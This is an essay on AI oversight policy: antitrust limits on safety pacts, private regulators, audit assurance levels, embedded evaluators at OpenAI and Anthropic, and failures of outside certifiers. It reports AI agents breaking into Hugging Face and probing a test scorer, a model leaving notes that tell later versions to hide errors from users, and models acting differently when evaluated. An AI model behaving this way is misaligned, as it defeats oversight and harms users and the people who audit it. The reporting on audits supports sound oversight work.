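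AI developers could reply that they would be preventing the sale of an unsafe product while continuing to compete. No court has ruled on such an agreement, so it is uncertain whether this defense would succeed. A rule that each company must finish certain tests before release would be easier to defend, because a company that passed early could release its model without waiting for the others. Each company may also pause on its own, as OpenAI did in August 2026, because antitrust law restricts agreements between companies, not independent decisions.

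SEC oversight gives FINRA some protection from antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas brokerages without telling the brokerages why. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. Twelve years later, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Court protected the exchange's fixed commission rates from an antitrust claim because the SEC supervised them. An AI authority that no regulator supervised would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*.

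Someone who wins an antitrust case can normally collect three times the harm suffered. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation can reduce this to the actual harm if it notifies the government of its standards work and its procedures are open and balanced. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so SAFA might reduce its own exposure while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still faced triple damages. SAFA would also have to show that a body founded by three competitors was balanced.

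The companies could ask the Department of Justice to review their plan and say whether it intends to challenge the plan. A favourable answer would reassure them, but it would not stop a competitor from suing. Only Congress could grant a full waiver. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Such an exemption would let Anthropic warn OpenAI about a new kind of attack, but it would not cover an agreement to slow development.

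A broader waiver could make careful coordination possible, but it would also remove one of the few legal protections for a company like Cohere. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the waiver to specific safety agreements that a government agency had approved in advance, and by setting an expiry date. The agency could then refuse an agreement that only protected the largest developers. Without such conditions, Gomez's accusation would be much harder to dismiss.

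### From voluntary to mandatory rules

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who founded the safety organisation LawZero, accepted that starting with voluntary rules might be pragmatic. But he told Kahn's newsletter that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones.

Hassabis has a reasonable argument for waiting. Tests of dangerous abilities are still unreliable, and a law that required a bad test could block harmless models and let dangerous ones through. A trial period would expose some of these mistakes. But a trial needs an end date, or at least a condition that ends it. Congress could, for example, require the body to publish the results of its first ten reviews and have an agency decide within six months whether the tests were ready. Hassabis's proposal includes no end date or condition, and the companies dropped the federal oversight that might have provided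 one.

At least one of SAFA's founders now agrees that voluntary rules are not enough. Amodei welcomed voluntary steps such as the White House Accord that AI companies signed in September, but he argued that the public would be in danger if even one company abandoned its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he called for a law instead. It would require tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and would cover companies' training and internal use of models as well as their release. The government could also block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Some critics want to go further, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who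 have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Amodei's plan does not necessarily make SAFA redundant, because the licensed third parties could include an organisation like it. A private authority could develop the tests and train the assessors while Congress debated the law, but it could also give Congress a reason to delay. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern without solving the problem. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Democrats will control Congress in 2027, but President Trump prefers "self-policing" and could veto a bill.

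If Congress did make a private body's rules compulsory, the Constitution would allow the body to help regulate the industry only under adequate government supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else. Four years later, it upheld a different coal law, under which producers proposed prices and a government commission made the final decision. FINRA relies on the second arrangement when it sends its rules to the SEC.

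The brokerage Alpine Securities has tested how far that supervision must go. A FINRA panel decided to expel Alpine for charging customers improper fees. FINRA later sought to expel it faster, claiming the firm had violated an order to stop. Alpine sued because the expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. The firm might have gone out of business by the time the SEC ruled.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably win this part of its case. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out. The court let FINRA continue its proceedings and did not decide Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's hearing officers hold their posts unconstitutionally. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. FINRA therefore kept most of its powers but could not use its most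 severe one, expulsion, against Alpine before the government had a chance to intervene.

The wider law on private regulators is unsettled, as litigation over horse racing shows. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to set and enforce safety rules for racing under FTC supervision. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the FTC had enough control over enforcement, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent several of the cases back for further consideration.

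A mandatory AI authority would face this problem whenever it failed a model. If its decision took effect immediately, the developer could argue, as Alpine did, that a private body had shut it out of the market before any public official had looked at the case. If the decision had to wait for a government review, the developer might release the model in the meantime. Congress could let the authority recommend a hold and require a federal agency to approve or reject it within a few days. The agency would need staff who could check the authority's technical findings in that time. If that agency were CAISI, it would probably need far more money and people.

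## Auditing, certification and accreditation

SAFA plans to accredit auditors, and Amodei wants a law that would license them, but neither plan specifies what an auditor would do inside a frontier developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the job as using non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. At the end of 2025 they found nobody doing all of this, and most outside assessors had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. In the summer of 2026 a small team got much more access at OpenAI. Its investigation went through every stage of an assessment, and someone could have distorted the result at each stage.

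### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. The review covered only that incident. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that it was planned to take two days at OpenAI but took six, over three visits.

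A developer has the most influence over an assessment's scope because it decides what outsiders may examine. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If he is right, an accurate report on one incident could still mislead readers about the company. Assessors can also distort the scope by examining what is best documented instead of what is most dangerous.

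An assessor also needs criteria. The Hugging Face team had no pass mark to apply and had to establish what the agents did and why. METR had a more definite question when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It had to judge whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, and it agreed that the evidence did. But Anthropic had written the conclusion, and a developer can get agreement more easily by wording its claims narrowly.

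Access caused the most trouble at OpenAI. The researchers depended on transcripts, the records of what the agents wrote and did. They noticed gaps and told OpenAI, which supplied a more complete set only on their last visit. An assessor who misses a gap cannot judge whether the omission was innocent or deliberate. For its review at Anthropic, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents are probably the hardest of these to tailor, because their authors may not have expected an outsider to read them. However, the company still chooses which ones to hand over.

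There was far too much material for three people to analyze, so they had AI agents read most of it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident.

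A model can also distort its own test results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in earlier work with OpenAI that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Even undistorted results may not apply elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results show much beyond the test's specific settings.

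METR and Redwood reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Another researcher could check the number against the transcripts, but the motive is a matter of interpretation. The two organisations admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. An assessor may therefore soften a report without any request from the developer.

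OpenAI read the draft before publication, and the researchers responded to its comments by changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions. A right to comment helps catch factual errors, but changes of emphasis are riskier because a damaging finding attracts much less attention on page 40 than on page 1. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay protects users if the problem is a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it mainly protects the company if the problem is that managers ignored a warning.

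OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but a description of how a company monitors its models, for example, could be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the monitoring works. One contract that Reuters saw lets a developer block publication of any confidential information.

The last step is follow-up. METR and Redwood had no power to require OpenAI to fix anything or to let them back in to check. OpenAI voluntarily signed an agreement with METR for further work in November. A developer can also make a report obsolete by changing the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and lapse when these change.

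### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much dishonesty by the company the audit could withstand. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit can catch | What can still defeat it |
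|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system by remote access, including its written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; a few documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the models' internals; samples of training data and logs; computing records; safety cases; staff in several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice | Long-running concealment, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
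| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models in full; any process or decision; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that no one has thought of |

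An AAL-1 auditor could say that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. To support that claim, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power, because a secret training run would leave a gap in the records of how its chips were used.

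The higher levels examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still miss risks. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. An auditor may examine the safest product while the company runs a riskier model internally. The company may later give the audited model a new tool or relax a filter. Parts that are safe alone may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that runs for hours. And a company may guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could then use the model without the service's safeguards.

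Independence requirements also rise with each level. AAL-1 needs only a statement of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 the auditor should have accreditation and wait for a set period before working for a former employer or client. At AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and several auditors would work under an oversight body that could inspect the audit. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 with verifying an arms control treaty and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to trust each other's AI safety commitments.

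In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples of it. Most assessments covered less. OpenAI, for example, arranged outside tests of GPT-5's abilities in fields such as deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, but these did not assess the company's decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. If large investments started soon, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

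METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has some features of AAL-2. It assesses companies instead of new releases, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically. Each participating company gave METR its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. But each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

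Some of the obstacles to going further are technical. Auditors have no reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power, and experts disagree on how large a change to a model should trigger a new audit. One promising method lets an assessor test a model inside a sealed computing environment, where the developer cannot see the tests and the assessor cannot copy the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems outside normal production.

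Qualified auditors are also scarce. An auditor may need to understand model training, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining specialists from several organisations under one lead auditor, who would hold no direct stake in the audited company and would be responsible for the whole audit. They also worry that companies have too little incentive to volunteer for audits, and that a rush to train auditors could reduce audits to checking boxes.

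Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if the proposal succeeded. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they think developers need. But the paper openly describes what each level would miss, which people mainly trying to sell audits would probably have left out.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

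Most of the assessors in these examples visited a developer or tested its models from outside, without the ongoing access of an embedded evaluator. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

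Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic will fund the work directly and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

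Evaluators' right to publish caused a dispute within weeks. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once.

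Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, it would need Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. When Anthropic named Faculty in September, it said it was still working out the details of access and reporting.

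OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. The details in the table come from OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, and from the assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, claims and periods only |
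| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | One run at first; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; selected tests and a handful of models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help OpenAI find and fix faults | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

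According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave notes advising its later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo's embedded researchers for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it would make OpenAI look bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential the team's right to explain publicly what limited its work.

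Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment and that OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee on the project. Transluce can ask for more access during the project and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

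Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction could matter more than the others. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but even its most alarming finding about that model would reach the committee and not the public. Outsiders have good reason to want these results, because models can do serious damage before release, as they did at Hugging Face.

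Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's role is closer to contract work than to auditing. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire declined.

Critics have focused on how freely assessors and employees can talk to each other. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, adds that OpenAI chooses in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that no standards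 for embedded evaluation exist yet.

An employee with a serious concern might well stay silent under such a rule, and contact with evaluators was already a sensitive matter at OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

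Transluce's pilot would probably count as AAL-1 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, with a few features of AAL-2, such as access to safety cases and old transcripts. Apollo had four months and a wide range of training records, which brings its audit closer to AAL-2. Neither audit could reliably expose deliberate deception, because OpenAI selects much of the evidence. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Both companies may widen access in 2027, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a more complete assessment early that year.

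### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

OpenAI and Anthropic also have certificates from firms that audit management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers. It must assess its AI's risks and effects on people, put someone in charge, audit itself and correct its mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must give reasons for any it leaves out.

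The certifier normally starts by checking that the required documents exist, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. The organisation must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year.

If a developer's procedures require a biology test before every release, the certifier might pick three recent releases and ask for the test results and the responsible manager's signature. The developer passes if these are in order. The certifier would not normally repeat the test or design a better one.

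The certificate is therefore evidence that the company has a working management system for the activities it chose to include, not that a given model is safe. A company could record that a model was dangerous, have an authorized executive accept the risk, release the model and keep its certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for organizations that certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all management systems and prohibits them from advising a client on how to build the system they will later judge. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies what an audit team has to know about AI and how the certifier should calculate the number of days an audit needs.

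National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check certifiers against these standards by reading their files and watching some of their audits. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so a firm without it can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic's certifier, Schellman, had ANAB accreditation when Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, but ISO had not yet published the specific rules in ISO/IEC 42006.

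Under this arrangement, an accreditation body checks the certifier, the certifier checks the developer's procedures, and only the developer tests the model itself.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The same division of work failed badly at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. European law required an outside certifier to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP's documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

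TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice of every visit. PIP's staff used the notice to hide the industrial gel and the paperwork that mentioned it. The quality system looked sound to the inspectors, who did not have implants tested or examine the company's business records. A German patient who later sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the use of industrial gel.

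The fraud came to light because surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants and French regulators investigated. The regulators found the industrial gel in March 2010.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that medical device certifiers had to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. German courts rejected a patient's claim, while a French appeals court found the certifier TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU has since tightened the law, and certifiers of high-risk devices must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

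### The Ali Enterprises fire

In August 2012 Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, received a certificate for SA8000, a private standard on working conditions that includes workplace safety. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of whom could not escape because exits were locked and windows were barred. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but the inspection should have established whether workers could escape a fire, whatever its cause.

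The Italian certifier RINA had subcontracted the inspection to a local firm and issued the certificate without sending its own staff to the factory. RINA was itself accredited by the organisation that oversees SA8000 certifiers, so the factory had been approved under a full system of inspection, certification and accreditation. The inspection also did not stop the factory from operating with poor fire alarms and a wooden floor that its owners had added without permission. RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths.

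Some doors may have been open on the day of the inspection. An inspector can learn what happens on other days only from the workers, who have to feel safe enough to answer. Managers can easily prevent candid answers by attending the interviews or choosing who is interviewed.

### Which of these failures AI auditors could repeat

OpenAI's right to choose which employees speak to Apollo creates the same weakness. Developers have better reasons for such limits than a factory owner does, since an engineer could reveal a valuable secret in conversation. That risk justifies a duty of confidentiality for the assessor, but it doesn't require the developer to hear about each conversation beforehand. A developer could also show an assessor one version of a model and run another, much as PIP prepared for its visits. An AAL-2 auditor would guard against this by recording statistical features of the audited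 model's output and comparing them with those of the model customers use.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, as PIP's did, so the danger of auditors inspecting paperwork instead of the product applies just as much. It applies much less to METR or Apollo, whose researchers run the models themselves.

Subcontracting will be common in AI auditing, since few organisations have experts in every field. Brundage and colleagues would make the lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, but RINA issued the Ali Enterprises certificate in its own name, and this did not protect the workers. A lead auditor should probably also have to do part of the inspection and repeat some of the subcontractors' tests.

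In other ways, AI auditors have a harder task. The inspectors of PIP and the factory failed to use simple tests that already existed. A laboratory could have identified PIP's gel from one sample, and anyone could have tried the factory's doors. There is no equally simple test for a dangerous model, so a surprise visit would achieve less at OpenAI than it would have at PIP. Some models also behave differently during an inspection.

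Early warnings may also be weaker for AI. Surgeons had reason to complain about ruptured implants years before the fraud came to light. Smaller incidents can also expose a faulty AI model, as the Hugging Face attack did. But a model that gives a group the means to build a biological weapon might cause no visible harm until the group uses the weapon.

Auditors of AI companies also have some advantages. AI agents leave transcripts of almost everything they write and do, and an auditor can copy these in full. TÜV Rheinland had no such record of what PIP's workers poured into each implant. If a developer kept the transcripts in logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, it would find it harder to hide things than PIP did. Such logs are part of AAL-4, but the tools to maintain them across a whole company do not yet exist.

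The other advantage is that there are few frontier developers. Certifiers of clothing factories have to inspect thousands of sites on small budgets, and the fee often covers only a short visit by a subcontractor. Even the most demanding AI audit might cost several million dollars a year, which a company with tens of billions in revenue can easily afford. However, an auditor that relies on developers for its fees may hesitate to report bad news.

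## Who pays the auditor, and how that affects the findings

Frontier developers choose most of their own assessors and pay some of them. Anthropic, for example, will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. Other industries mostly do the same. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly.

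An auditor paid by the company it audits has several reasons to be lenient. A client who dislikes a report can hire someone else next year, and a reputation for leniency may attract other firms that want an easy audit. A lenient auditor can also charge less, because it can skip expensive tests if both sides already know what the report will conclude. The auditor need not be consciously dishonest. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

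### How much a pass is worth

Suppose auditors examine 100 models and pass all 70 that meet the standard. An honest auditor catches 90 per cent of the other 30, so 27 fail and 3 pass. Of the 73 models that pass, 70 comply, so a customer can be 96 per cent confident that a model with a pass meets the standard. An auditor who catches only 30 per cent of the non-compliant models fails 9 and passes 21. Then only 70 of the 91 models that pass comply, and the customer's confidence should be 77 per cent.

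In general, if a share q of models comply and the auditor catches a share d of those that do not,

chance that a model with a pass complies = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

Without any audit, the customer could have assumed a 70 per cent chance of compliance, so the lenient auditor's pass raised that chance by only 7 percentage points. The lenient auditor also passed seven times as many bad models as the honest one, and the two auditors' certificates may look identical.

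A developer can weaken an audit even if every auditor is honest, by hiring several and publishing only the best report. If three auditors each catch 90 per cent of bad models and their mistakes are unrelated, a bad model gets at least one pass 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). About 8 of the 30 bad models then have a pass to show customers, and a model with a pass has a 90 per cent chance of complying instead of 96 per cent. With three lenient auditors, 29 of the 30 would get a pass, and a pass would be barely more informative than no audit.

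### Lerner and Tirole on choosing a certifier

Customers who know which auditors are lenient can discount those auditors' reports, so a developer does not always gain by choosing the most lenient one. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes which certifier a firm would choose in that case. In the model, the owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, which studies it, may ask for changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it.

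Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a simple version of the mathematics. The product's value to users is

U = a + b + c

Here a is what everybody already knows about the product's strength, and b is hidden quality, which neither the sponsor nor the users know but the certifier can discover. The third term, c, stands for concessions to users, such as a lower price, which reduce the sponsor's profit π. Users adopt the product if they expect U to be at least zero. The certifier endorses it if

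a + b + c + απ ≥ 0

where α is the weight the certifier gives to the sponsor's profit. A certifier with an α of zero cares only about users, and one with a high α will endorse worse products. Users know each certifier's α. They therefore treat an endorsement as evidence that b is above that certifier's cut-off, and no more.

A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more people. If concessions are fixed, the sponsor does best with the friendliest certifier that users would still believe. Suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, the sponsor's profit is 8, and there are no concessions. For a fairly well-regarded product with a = −2, users will adopt only if b averages at least 2 among endorsed products. A certifier can achieve this by endorsing everything with b above −6, which is 80 per cent of cases. For a doubtful product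 with a = −6, the average has to be at least 6, so the cut-off rises to 2 and the certifier endorses only 40 per cent. The first certifier has an α of 1 and the second an α of one half.

The general result is that the weaker a product looks beforehand, the stricter the certifier its sponsor chooses and the more the sponsor concedes to users. Among AI developers, a newcomer would choose a strict assessor to make up for its lack of reputation, while the developers that customers trust most would choose the friendliest assessors and get the least scrutiny. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, its business partner, fits this prediction, but a single choice is weak evidence, and Anthropic has also let METR review its work.

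Lerner and Tirole also found that regulating the choice of certifier cannot improve on the sponsor's own choice for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation does harm for attractive ones. These conclusions are much less convincing for frontier AI. In their basic model, users suffer if quality is poor, so they have good reason to demand a credible certifier. A bank that buys an AI model to write software has little reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. If customers do not demand strict testing for that danger, the developer has no commercial need to choose a strict assessor. The sponsor in the theory also does not know its product's quality, whereas an AI developer has usually tested its model for months. The developer could therefore pick an assessor who is unlikely to find a fault it already knows about.

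Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in information technology and telecommunications. As predicted, bodies that favoured the owners of a technology demanded fewer concessions, such as free use of patents, from them. The evidence is limited because the sample included only bodies that had survived, and because patent rules differ greatly from safety tests. The pattern was also weaker in fields with few competing bodies. The theory suggests that when owners have few bodies to choose from, a friendly body may have to demand large concessions so that users will believe it, while a strict one may ask for little to attract strong products. AI has few assessors, so one that attaches many conditions to a pass is not necessarily strict.

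### The credit-ratings model

Some customers do not discount lenient reports. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models the agencies that companies pay to rate their bonds, and assumes that some investors take every rating at face value. In the model, an agency weighs the fee for a favourable rating against the damage to its reputation if the bond later fails, and the company can decline to buy a rating it dislikes.

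Under these conditions, agencies inflate ratings most when many investors are trusting and failures are unlikely, as in an economic boom. Adding a second agency can make matters worse because it gives the company another chance to get a good rating. The three economists recommended that companies pay before they learn the rating and that every rating become public, since a company that paid in advance could still hide a bad result. In 2008, New York's attorney general and the agencies agreed on upfront payment.

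Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies that fit the theory. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to new business.

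The worst dangers from AI are rare, so an assessor might approve unsafe models for years before one caused a disaster and damaged the assessor's reputation. A public register of every assessment a developer commissions, including those it cancels, would at least make it harder to hide bad results. The register could omit confidential findings and still show that a developer had hired three assessors but published only one report.

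### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these problems comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

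Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, which began in 2009 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
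- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also checked plants still audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have been writing down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

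Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. The first two columns of this table are from the trial's results, and the last two are calculated from them, assuming auditors passed every reading that was really within the limit.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to engineers | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Violations that auditors reported | Chance that a pass was correct |
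|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 56% | 85% | 35% | 66% |
| New | 62% | 67% | 86% | 92% |

Auditors under the old system were thus about as lenient as the worse auditor in the invented example, and those under the new system were almost as strict as the honest one. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the trial probably did not simply attract more honest people.

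Plants under the new system also became cleaner. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants risked the heaviest penalties from an accurate report. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

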